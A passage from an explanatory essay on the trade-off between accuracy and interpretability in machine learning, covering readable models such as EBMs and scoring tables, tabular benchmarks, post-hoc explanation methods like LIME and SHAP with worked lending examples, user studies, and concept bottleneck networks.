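When errors are rare, the larger class can even have the smaller estimation gap. The limits calculated above shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times more data makes them ten times smaller. But if a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation gap can shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase in data makes it a hundred times smaller. Dziugaite and colleagues note that if F contains such a model and S does not, this faster rate can outweigh the advantage of a smaller class. S then has a larger estimation gap than F, and its best model is also less accurate.

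### When a readable model exists but is hard to find

A readable class of models can have no approximation gap and still be impractical, because its accurate models may be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three lists of yes–no conditions. In a hospital, such a rule might flag a patient who meets every condition on at least one list. A doctor can read it easily, but computer scientists believe that no efficient method can always find an accurate rule in this form, even when one fits the data perfectly.

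An efficient method exists if the result doesn't have to be readable. Any rule of this kind can be rewritten as one long checklist. Each item joins one condition from each list with "or", and the patient must pass every item. With 20 yes–no inputs there are 40 possible conditions, counting each input and its opposite, and 40³ = 64,000 possible items. A computer can start with all of them and, for each training patient who should be flagged, delete the items that patient fails. This is quick, but the remaining checklist may have thousands of items. The method may also need more training data, because the number of cases needed grows with the cube of the number of inputs rather than in proportion to it. Finding the readable form takes more computing power here, even though that form could predict just as well.

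### Putting a price on simplicity

When developers can feasibly find the most accurate model at each level of simplicity, they can calculate how much accuracy they lose by choosing a simpler one. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes a model as a series of steps by which a person could read it or build it up, such as adding one variable to an equation or one question to a tree. The simplest measure of interpretability is the number of steps. Plotting the accuracy of the best model for each number of steps gives a curve that shows how much accuracy a simpler model loses on a given data set.

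The number of steps doesn't always capture how easily a person can follow a model. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of estimating a child's age from height and weight. With the inputs rescaled, the best equation is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight,

with a mean squared error of 0.25. Someone who reads the height term first has a rough but sensible estimate, with an error of 1.13. Someone who starts with the weight term sees an equation in which heavier children are younger. Its error is 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 from using no inputs at all. The researchers therefore let users give weight to the accuracy of the intermediate steps too. This has its own cost. If the height term has to be as accurate as possible by itself, its error falls to 0.42, but the error after the second step is 0.39 instead of 0.25. So the price depends on what the user means by interpretable.

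They also applied the method to average test scores in California schools. They started with an equation that used only the percentage of pupils who qualified for subsidised lunches. Its error was 0.122, on a scale where predicting the average for every school gives 1. In four steps they added district income, the percentage of pupils learning English and spending per pupil, and corrected the weight on subsidised lunches. The error fell to 0.097. The best possible linear equation had an error of 0.095, so the simpler one was only 0.002 worse. But these errors measure how well each equation fits the data used to build it, and the comparison includes only linear equations. A random forest might predict the scores of new schools better than either.

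## How interpretable models compare with black boxes on tabular data

Researchers use benchmarks to test whether black boxes predict better than readable models such as the equation for California schools. In a benchmark, they train and score many models in the same way on a collection of data sets. The results depend heavily on which readable models they include, because the strongest ones can fit far more patterns than a hand-made scoring table.

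### Scoring tables and optimal trees

One way to build a scoring table such as NEWS is to train a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, but rounding can lose a lot of information. Suppose four yes-or-no risk factors have weights of 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Rounding gives the first factor one point and the others none. A patient with all three smaller risks then scores zero, although together they add 1.2, nearly as much as the first factor. Newer methods limit the number of conditions and search directly for the whole-number points that fit the data best. Here, the search might give the first factor three points and each of the others one.

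Optimal tree algorithms such as GOSDT can find the best balance of error and size without checking every tree, because they can rule out many at once. Suppose each leaf adds a penalty of 0.01, and the best tree so far has six leaves and a 14% error rate, for a total of 0.20. If a certain set of initial questions already produces six finished leaves that misclassify 15% of all cases, every tree that begins with those questions has a total of at least 0.21, so the algorithm can discard them all without building them.

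*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this search on 79 data sets with yes–no outcomes. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than those from the standard algorithm and predicted almost as well, but they took about 100 times longer to train.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) uses curves where a scoring table uses points. Each input variable has its own curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves. For a yes–no outcome with probability p, the formula is

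ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ),

where β₀ is a starting score and f₁ is the curve for the first variable, x₁.

Suppose a lender's model has a starting score of −2.5. An applicant earns £30,000 a year, and the income curve has a height of +0.2 at that point. She spends 45% of her income on debt, which adds 0.7, and she has never missed a payment, which subtracts 0.4. Her total is

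−2.5 + 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.4 = −2.0,

so her estimated chance of default is 1 / (1 + e²), or 11.9%. The lender can tell her that her debt payments raised the estimate most. As with a scoring table, this explanation has complete fidelity.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves are made from small decision trees. All the curves start flat. In each round, the algorithm goes through the variables one at a time. For income, it trains a small tree that uses only income to predict the model's current errors, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It does the same for debt payments, using the updated errors, and starts the next round after it has gone through every variable.

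After thousands of rounds, the trees that use only income add up to one income curve, so the user can look at the curve and ignore the trees. An ordinary gradient-boosted model also adds up small trees, but each tree can split on several variables, so nobody can separate the total into one curve per variable.

A model with only single-variable curves has the same weakness as the additive score for the two drugs. EBMs can therefore include pairwise terms, which capture interactions between two variables. After fitting the single curves, the algorithm estimates how much each pair would reduce the remaining errors. It keeps the most useful pairs and trains a term for each, again in many small steps. If an income–debt term adds 0.3 for the lender's applicant, her total rises to −1.7 and her estimated risk to 15.4%.

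The user sees a line graph for each variable, a colour map for each pair, and a list of contributions for each applicant. The model still cannot represent patterns that involve three or more variables at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, a 2026 paper, notes that GAMs predict less well on data sets where complex interactions dominate.

Pairwise terms help much more on some data sets than on others. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trained EBMs with and without them on six data sets. On 70,692 diabetes records, the AUC was 0.829 without pairs and 0.831 with them, while logistic regression scored 0.825. On bicycle-hire records, the root-mean-square error was 141.9 for linear regression, 99.8 for the EBM without pairs and 49.4 for the EBM with them. One likely reason is that people hire bicycles at different hours on working days and at weekends, so a single time-of-day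 curve can't fit both.

### Studies that found little or no loss

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of data sets. The paper recommends that developers start with a simple model, try a generalized additive model (GAM) next, and measure the performance gained from each increase in complexity.

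In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. Their extensive search for good settings took 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This contradicts the belief that only a black box can be highly accurate, but it doesn't rule out that black boxes predict slightly better on average.

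Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou tested simpler models on nearly 100 classification data sets, in areas such as medical diagnosis, pricing and bankruptcy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a more explainable model could replace the black box on almost 70% of the data sets without losing accuracy. The article describes such models as a few simple rules or a small linear equation, and suggests that people can follow at most about seven rules.

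This is encouraging for a lender, but the simpler model was less accurate on about three data sets in ten, and the lender can't tell in advance whether its own records will be such a case. The article's advice is to train both a simple model and a black box, and use the simple one if the difference is insignificant.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable models with each other and did not include any black boxes. They trained nine for regression (predicting a number, such as a price), using 137 data sets, and seven for classification (predicting a category, such as default or no default), using 79.

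The models ranked clearly on regression, with EBMs first. They were followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Ordinary linear regression was in the lowest group. Billa and colleagues could also use simple properties of a data set, such as how closely the outcome followed a straight line, to predict fairly well which of two models would perform better on it.

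In classification, EBMs scored only slightly higher than the other models, whose scores overlapped heavily apart from one weak method. It was almost impossible to predict from a dataset's properties which model would do best. Most decisions in credit, medicine and justice are classification problems, so a lender or hospital may need to try several interpretable models on its own records.

### Boosted trees and foundation models in TabArena

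*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that its organisers update as new models appear. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality and small size. For each model that allows tuning, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. The EBM's developers supplied its range of settings.

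TabArena ranks models with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model gains points by predicting better than other models on the same data set. A model rated 400 points above another should predict better about 91% of the time. TabArena fixes the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the full leaderboard as it stood at the end of October 2026. They were presenting a competing model of their own, which came 11th of 99 entries. The technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from another developer, lists nearly the same rating for CatBoost, a widely used gradient-boosted model. These are the ratings at the two dates:

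| | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, tuned | 1,236 | 1,220 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,475 | 1,389 |
| Highest-rated entry | 1,569 (RealMLP) | 1,957 (Kumo-Tabular) |

Based on their ratings, CatBoost should have predicted better than the EBM on about 80% of data sets in 2025 and 72% in 2026. The drop may not reflect a real improvement by the EBM, because a model's rating also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

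The gap between the EBM and the best black box has grown. The leader in 2025 was RealMLP, a neural network whose rating implied it would beat the tuned EBM on about 87% of data sets. For Kumo-Tabular, the leader in 2026, the implied figure is nearly 99%. The best version of the EBM, which combines several settings, came 58th.

The ten highest-rated entries are now all tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives the network past loans with their outcomes, alongside a new application, and it makes a prediction without further training. That prediction can depend on every past loan in the table and on all of the network's weights, so the lender has no curve to read.

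The EBM also falls much further behind boosted trees in regression than in classification, even though it was the best readable model for regression in the benchmark by Billa and colleagues. In TabArena's October 2026 results, with several settings combined for each model, CatBoost led the EBM by 98 points on the 38 classification data sets and by 371 points on the 13 regression data sets. Based on these gaps, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 64% of classification data sets and 89% of regression data sets. The regression estimate is less certain because it comes from fewer data sets.

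Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. For classification, this is still roughly true of EBMs and boosted trees, but it isn't true of foundation models, and it wasn't fully true of simple linear models either. The best linear entry in the October 2026 leaderboard has a rating of 988, 266 points below the best EBM, while the best CatBoost entry is only 146 points above that EBM. A lender that replaces a linear model with an EBM may therefore gain more than it would by then switching to boosted trees.

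In the 2025 results, tuning the EBM took a median of 1,332 seconds per 1,000 cases, less than CatBoost (1,658) or RealMLP (6,565).

### Problems with the comparisons

Averages can hide large losses on individual data sets. Leaving out the pairwise terms made the EBM's results somewhat worse or hardly changed them on five of Koike's six data sets, but it doubled the error on the sixth, the bicycle records. A company that chose the simpler version based only on an average could lose much more accuracy on its own data.

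Unequal tuning can also create or hide a gap. Billa and colleagues point out that an earlier study found its new kind of GAM could beat the EBM, but had set the EBM's number of pairwise terms to zero. When Billa and colleagues allowed these terms, the EBM often did better. Koike left the competing models on their default settings but trained his own model ten times on each portion of the data and kept the version with the lowest training error.

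TabArena treats the EBM more fairly. It limits training to one hour for each configuration on one portion of the data, but the EBM did not stop at the limit, which may have helped it slightly. Some of TabArena's organisers develop competing models, including RealMLP, although they publish their code and results for others to check.

TabArena is also limited to data sets where a random split into training and test cases is appropriate. A lender, by contrast, trains a model on past loans to predict future ones, and the economy may change in between. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that includes tests across time and between groups, but none of its 41 entries is an EBM.

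Billa and colleagues tried a version of this test by making the outcomes in the test data differ from those in the training data, for example by changing the share of positive cases. EBMs remained among the best readable models for regression, while decision trees fell in the ranking. The comparison included no black boxes, so it can't show whether readable models handle change better than black boxes.

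The most accurate GAMs may also be hard to read. The default EBM in Koike's experiments allows up to five pairwise terms for each input variable, so a model with 30 variables could have 30 line graphs and 150 colour maps. A loan officer could look up the contributions for one applicant but would struggle to check the whole model. TabArena also trains eight copies of each EBM on different portions of the data and averages their predictions, so the score comes from a larger model than the single EBM whose graphs a user would normally see.

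The graphs can be hard to interpret even when there are few of them. Koike argues that EBM curves often have so many bumps and sudden changes that experts can't compare them with what they know. His alternative, BAM, adds up a small number of smooth hills and valleys, each usually depending on two variables. With 15 of these, BAM had a typical error of 66.0 on the bicycle records, much better than the EBM without pairs but worse than the EBM with them.

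On California house prices, BAM's error was 0.589, the EBM's was 0.550 without pairwise interactions, and the EBM's was 0.462 with them. So there can be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability even among readable models, and a benchmark that treats every GAM as equally interpretable won't show it. Billa and colleagues compared complexity only within families of similar models because they knew of no fair way to compare a tree with a formula.

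### What one or two points of AUC mean for a lender

Elo ratings reflect how often one model beats another, but not by how much. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than a given model's, averaged over the data sets. For yes–no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. In the October 2026 classification results, improvability was 22.1% for the best version of the EBM, 19.0% for CatBoost and 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular.

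Suppose the best method on a lender's records has an AUC of 0.85, or an error (1 − AUC) of 0.15. If the average figures applied, the EBM's error would be 0.15 / (1 − 0.221) = 0.192, for an AUC of about 0.808. CatBoost's AUC would be 0.815 and that of Kumo-Tabular, the foundation model, would be 0.841. The EBM would therefore trail CatBoost by less than 0.01 and Kumo-Tabular by about 0.03. These are rough estimates because the averages include some tasks with more than two possible answers, for which TabArena measures error differently.

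To see what such gaps mean in practice, suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 1,000 of them would default. The lender refuses everyone whose risk score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and good payers follow separate bell curves of the same width.

The lender could set the threshold so that it wrongly refuses 10% of the good payers, which is 900 people. A better model would then catch more defaulters. Or it could set the threshold so that it catches half of the defaulters, which is 500 people, and a better model would refuse fewer good payers. The table shows both choices:

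| AUC | Defaulters caught, with 900 good payers refused | Good payers refused, with 500 defaulters caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 484 | 965 |
| 0.82 | 505 | 880 |
| 0.83 | 527 | 797 |
| 0.84 | 550 | 718 |

Raising AUC by one point, from 0.81 to 0.82, lets the lender identify 21 more defaulters or avoid refusing 85 good payers. Raising it by two points lets the lender identify 43 more defaulters or avoid refusing 168 good payers. Whether this is worth giving up a readable model depends on how much the lender loses on each default, how much harm a wrong refusal does, and how many mistakes the lender could find and correct by reading the model.

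Real scores may not follow bell curves, and two models with the same AUC can catch different numbers of defaulters at the same threshold. A lender should therefore count how many defaulters each model misses and how many good borrowers it wrongly flags on the lender's own past loans, at the threshold it plans to use.

A lender also needs enough past loans for the count to be reliable. On the 712 Titanic passengers in Koike's experiments, pairwise terms raised the EBM's average AUC from 0.857 to 0.865, but the scores typically varied by about 0.04 between test portions. On the 70,692 diabetes records, they varied by only about 0.002. A lender with tens of thousands of past loans may be able to detect a one-point difference between two models, but one with a few hundred probably can't.

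## Explanations added after training and what people learn from them

A lender that wants the accuracy of boosted trees or a foundation model can keep the black-box model and add explanations after training. The two best-known methods are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. Both change the inputs and record how the outputs change. Neither alters the model, so its AUC stays the same, but the explanations may not accurately reflect how the model works.

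### How LIME works

LIME explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model around it. For a loan applicant, it takes four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of her application, for example with a little more income or a little less debt.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the predicted risk of default.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to her real application.
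4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear equation, to these predictions. Its weights are the explanation.

Suppose the applicant spends 45% of her income on debt. For people like her, the black box predicts a 10% risk when this figure is below 40%, and adds 2 points of risk for every percentage point above 40, so it predicts a 20% risk for her. If LIME's copies all lie between 41% and 49%, its equation has a slope of 2, which is exact for small changes.

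The equation is misleading for large changes. If she used it to predict her risk at 30%, she would expect a fall of 30 points, which is more than her entire risk. The actual fall would be 10 points. Fitting the equation to copies from a wider range doesn't solve the problem. If the copies are spread evenly from 30% to 60% and weighted equally, the slope is about 1.5, which is too low for applicants above 40% and too high for those below.

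### How SHAP works

SHAP starts from the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the input variables. It uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The score for variable j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where p is the number of variables and the sum covers every set S of the other variables. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values taken from other people. The formula therefore measures how much the prediction changes when j joins the known variables, and averages this over all the orders in which the variables could become known.

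For a small example, suppose a black box uses only two facts: whether an applicant has high debts and whether she has missed a payment. It predicts these risks of default:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 2% | 10% |
| High debts | 6% | 30% |

The four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average prediction is 12%. Our applicant has high debts and a missed payment, so her prediction is 30%. If we knew only about her debts, we would average the bottom row and get 18%. If we knew only about the missed payment, we would average the right-hand column and get 20%. With two variables there are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

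score for debts = ½(18 − 12) + ½(30 − 20) = 8

score for missed payment = ½(20 − 12) + ½(30 − 18) = 10

The scores add up to 18 points, which is exactly the difference between her 30% and the average of 12%.

With 30 variables there are more than a billion sets, so the software usually samples them, although a faster version exists for models made of trees. The scores also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared her only with people who have low debts and no missed payments, the starting point would be 2% and her scores would be 12 and 16.

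Her scores are correct, but she could easily misread them. The table shows that paying off her debts would lower her risk by 20 points, from 30% to 10%, but their score of 8 suggests a drop of only 8 points. The numbers differ because SHAP averages the effect of her debts over cases where the missed payment is known and cases where it isn't, whereas she wants to know what happens if her debts change and the missed payment stays on her record.

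### Whether a partial explanation is good enough

As Rudin has argued, an explanation that matched the black box for every applicant could replace the black box. So a readable explanation of a model that really is too complex to read must be wrong about some cases or leave them out, and the reader usually can't tell which ones.

Crook and colleagues reply that a partial explanation can still be useful, and this holds for our applicant. She only needs to know that her risk would be 10% without the high debts, which the lender can confirm by running the model once more. That statement is completely accurate, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

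I think both sides are right about different purposes. A partial explanation can reveal a fault, but it can't show that there are none. An auditor who must confirm that a model never penalises people for a certain characteristic needs to know about every case, so Rudin's objection applies in full. For narrower purposes, the explanation has to answer the user's question, and SHAP often doesn't.

### What attribution scores cannot show

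Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods for scoring each input variable can be no better than guessing when the user wants to know how a model would respond to a change.

Suppose a lender's model predicts risk from income alone. SHAP then gives income the whole difference between an applicant's prediction and the average. If her predicted risk is 12% and the average is 10%, the score for income is +2 percentage points. Two models could both produce these numbers, even if earning slightly more would lower her predicted risk in one and raise it in the other. Her score would be the same in both, so she can't tell from it which effect a higher income would have.

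The theorem extends this to models with many variables, under three conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Also, if the model just adds up one curve per variable, each score depends only on that variable's curve. SHAP meets both requirements, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks.
- The comparison data include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
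- The model comes from a flexible class, which can follow any pattern near the applicant and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these conditions, the class contains a model for every combination of score and behaviour near the applicant. Suppose she uses a rule to decide from the scores whether her risk rises or falls with income. If the rule is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time for every model where risk rises, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time for every model where risk falls. She could get the same guarantees by ignoring the scores and answering "rises" at random 80% of the time.

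This is a worst-case result for someone who knows nothing else about the model. It doesn't cover linear models, where the scores do show the effect of a change, or LIME, whose weights need not add up to any particular total. Real training might also produce models that behave less erratically than the ones in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. They trained ten neural networks on each and used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responds much to that input at all. They checked these predictions by changing the input and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes did much better on some of the tabular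 data sets, but not all, and every method did about as well as guessing on images.

They recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model enough times to find out. One variable may need few runs, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's reaction to a group of ten pixels more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. With this method, the user gets fidelity by using more computing power.

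Another possible remedy is to score related inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for methods that score whole groups.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried this on 13 real data sets with four types of black-box model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

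For SHAP, the researchers sorted many training cases into 20 groups by one variable, such as income, and averaged that variable's SHAP scores in each group to get a curve. They did this for every variable and added up the curves to predict new cases. They treated LIME the same way after converting its slopes into contributions. For example, a slope of 0.4 for an applicant 15 points above the average becomes a contribution of 6. They fitted only the overall level to the data, so that the fitting method could not make up for a poor explanation.

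They also tested two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction if everyone had the same value of one variable. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of many small changes in that variable, to avoid unrealistic combinations such as a very low income with a very large mortgage.

The table shows how well each set of curves predicted real outcomes and how much of the variation in the black box's predictions it reproduced. The AUC figures cover only the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, while the last column covers all 13.

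| Predictor | AUC | Variation in the black box reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, average of four types | 0.917 | |
| GAM with smooth curves, trained on the data | 0.900 | |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 | 80% |
| PDP curves | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model, trained on the data | 0.883 | |
| ALE curves | 0.870 | 71% |
| LIME curves | 0.845 | 54% |

The SHAP curves' AUC was 0.022 lower than the black box's and within 0.005 of the GAM's. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with explanations "performs well", and that their results tend to contradict Rudin's advice. The lender keeps the black box's higher AUC, and its staff see nearly as much as they would with a GAM.

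Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the gain in accuracy would help a lender catch more defaulters. If there were 1,000 defaulters among the applicants and the lender refused 900 good payers, it would catch about 751 of the defaulters with an AUC of 0.917, compared with 702 with an AUC of 0.900. However, the GAM had no pairwise terms, so a stronger readable model such as an EBM might have narrowed the gap.

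The comparison also leaves out the fact that the GAM's curves are the whole model, whereas the SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. Much of what they miss is interactions, which are probably also why the black box predicts better. If the black box refuses an applicant because of an unusual combination of circumstances, the explanation may therefore omit the reason.

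Selbæk and Hammer prove a similar point. If the input variables are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible summary of the model that uses one curve per variable. This guarantee no longer holds when variables are correlated. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.85, the PDP curves reproduced about 90% of the variation in a random forest's predictions but only 54% in a neural network's. SHAP beat PDP on the real data but was slightly worse on simulated data with independent variables.

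They acknowledge several other limits. Their test measures how much information an explanation contains, not whether anyone can understand it, so an explanation spread over forty variables could score well and be useless. Describing interactions can't improve an explanation's score. They didn't check whether a different number of groups would change the results, and they left out a data set on which the PDP curves for one model failed so badly that the result dominated the averages. They also say that fidelity can't settle the argument with Rudin, which involves whether people can audit and challenge decisions.

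The study also gives reason to distrust some existing measures of explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether six measures, including their own, rated the intact versions as better. Their measure did so 97% of the time. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few variables did so only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Random damage can make one variable stand out, so the explanation looks simpler but is less accurate.

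### What people understand

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if readers draw the wrong conclusions from it. In *It’s Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested people's understanding in two policy settings, with 168 US-based participants in each. One group worked in schools and saw models that predict which students will fail. The other worked in real estate and saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000.

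Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP. For each model, participants saw which variables mattered most overall. For the interpretable model, they also saw the tree diagram or equation. They then had to predict each model's output for a particular student or house and pick the variable that was most important to the model.

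On average, people did about equally well with interpretable models and black boxes on both tasks, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. In the school study, they were best at predicting the output of the random forest without SHAP, which came with the least information. In the housing study, they did best with SHAP. When asked which variable was most important, they did worst with the decision tree, often because they chose the variable at the top of the diagram.

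Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information can overwhelm people, and that users don't need to know how a model works to know what it does. But the tasks were a limited test of understanding. Each participant predicted only one output per model, and a teacher might guess correctly from experience that a student with past failures would be flagged. The second task also confused some participants because it showed them one student or house but asked about the whole model.

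The study's accuracy results also give weaker support than its authors imply for the claim that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, the best black box was correct for about 85% and the best interpretable model for about 78%. But participants never saw that black box, a boosted-tree model called XGBoost. They used a random forest, which was correct for about 78%, the same as the decision tree.

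Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested the assumed order more directly. They combined charts from earlier papers into one ranking, from easiest to hardest to explain: linear regression, decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles such as random forests, and deep neural networks. In the first of two experiments, they measured the accuracy of all five types on a simpler and a more complex data set, and asked users how well they could understand each type. Users' ratings didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, and the trade-off depended on the situation, including how complex the data were.

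In the second experiment, Herm and colleagues added different types of explanation to the most accurate model. A lender, for example, might show an applicant which variables mattered, what would change the decision, or similar past cases. Explanations could raise the ratings, but the type made a large difference. The experiment measured which explanations people preferred, not whether they described the model correctly, so a convincing explanation with low fidelity could do well.

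In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) did find the expected order among 40 cost experts at a German car manufacturer, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The experts learned about three models for estimating how a design change would affect a car's cost, rated how explainable each was on a seven-point scale, and then chose a model for each of 16 scenarios.

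| Model | Estimation error | Explainability rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar past products | 13.8 | 6.7 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 11.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Boosted regression | 8.8 | 2.7 | 26% |

The experts chose a less accurate model about three-quarters of the time, even though they had seen the error figures. They cared more about explainability when a project was unpredictable or at an early stage, or when estimated costs were far above target. In those situations they expected to have to question the estimate and defend it to colleagues. Hammann and Wouters recorded how well the experts felt they understood the models but did not test that understanding. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the experts faced no consequences for choosing a less accurate model.

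These results make it hard to defend a chart like DARPA's, which gives each type of model a single position for explainability. The car company's experts placed their three models in the expected order, but the participants in the school and housing studies did not. Linear regression was among the best models for identifying the most important variable but among the weaker ones for predicting an output, so its position depends on the task. A lender would have to test its own loan officers on the decisions they make, including whether they can spot a wrong prediction. Neither Bell and colleagues nor Hammann and Wouters asked participants to spot wrong predictions.

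## Neural networks trained under interpretability constraints

An explanation added after training can misdescribe a network, because nothing in the training made the network easy to describe. Developers can instead train the network so that part of its calculation is readable. Some methods make the network base its answers on named concepts, and others remove most of its connections. Both add a constraint, so the network may predict less accurately or need more computing power.

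### Predicting through named concepts

A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained neural networks to work similarly. One part, g, turns the image x into a score for each concept on a fixed list. Another part, f, turns those scores into the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Since f never receives the image, the answer can depend only on the concept scores.

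Almost any network can become a concept bottleneck model. The developer gives one layer exactly one unit per concept and adds a penalty for concept scores that differ from the right ones. The training images therefore need a label for every concept as well as for the answer, but new images don't. For each training case, the combined loss is

loss on the answer + λ × total loss on the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Suppose one version of a network has an answer loss of 0.20 and a concept loss of 0.50, and another has 0.25 and 0.30. With λ = 0.1 the first version is better, at 0.25 against 0.28. With λ = 1 the second is better, at 0.55 against 0.70.

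Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from images and f to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the network is in use.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on g's predicted concepts, so f can adjust to g's mistakes.
- Joint training teaches both at once with the combined loss. When λ is close to zero this gives an ordinary network, and when λ is very large it approaches sequential training.

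They tested all three on two tasks. The first was to grade severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts. The second was to identify the species of bird in 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Network | X-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
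| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as comparable to ordinary networks on both tasks. This is fair for the X-rays, where the bottleneck did not reduce performance. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. The description is generous for the birds, where independent training led to over a third more mistakes than an ordinary network made. The network in the last row of the table is arguably the better comparison, because it also learned from the concept labels but did not have to base its answer on them. Even the joint bottleneck misidentified 3.7 more birds per hundred than that network did.

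Good concepts can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. On the X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear version of the problem to see when this might happen. They compared the two models' excess errors, meaning how far each is from the best possible model because its training data are limited. With plenty of data,

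bottleneck's excess error / ordinary model's excess error ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² measure the noise in the answers and the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 inputs, an answer noise of 9 and a concept noise of 1, the bottleneck has at most 11% of the ordinary model's excess error. If we swap the two noise levels, the limit rises to 90%, so the concepts may save very little data.

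The bottleneck also helped when a misleading pattern in the training images was missing from the test images. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path. For the test they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Many species share concepts such as wing colour, so the bottleneck models saw each concept against many backgrounds and had less reason to associate it with any one of them. The researchers call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to help as much.

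### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct the bone spur score, and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They did not test radiologists working with the system, who might miss the network's mistakes or add their own.

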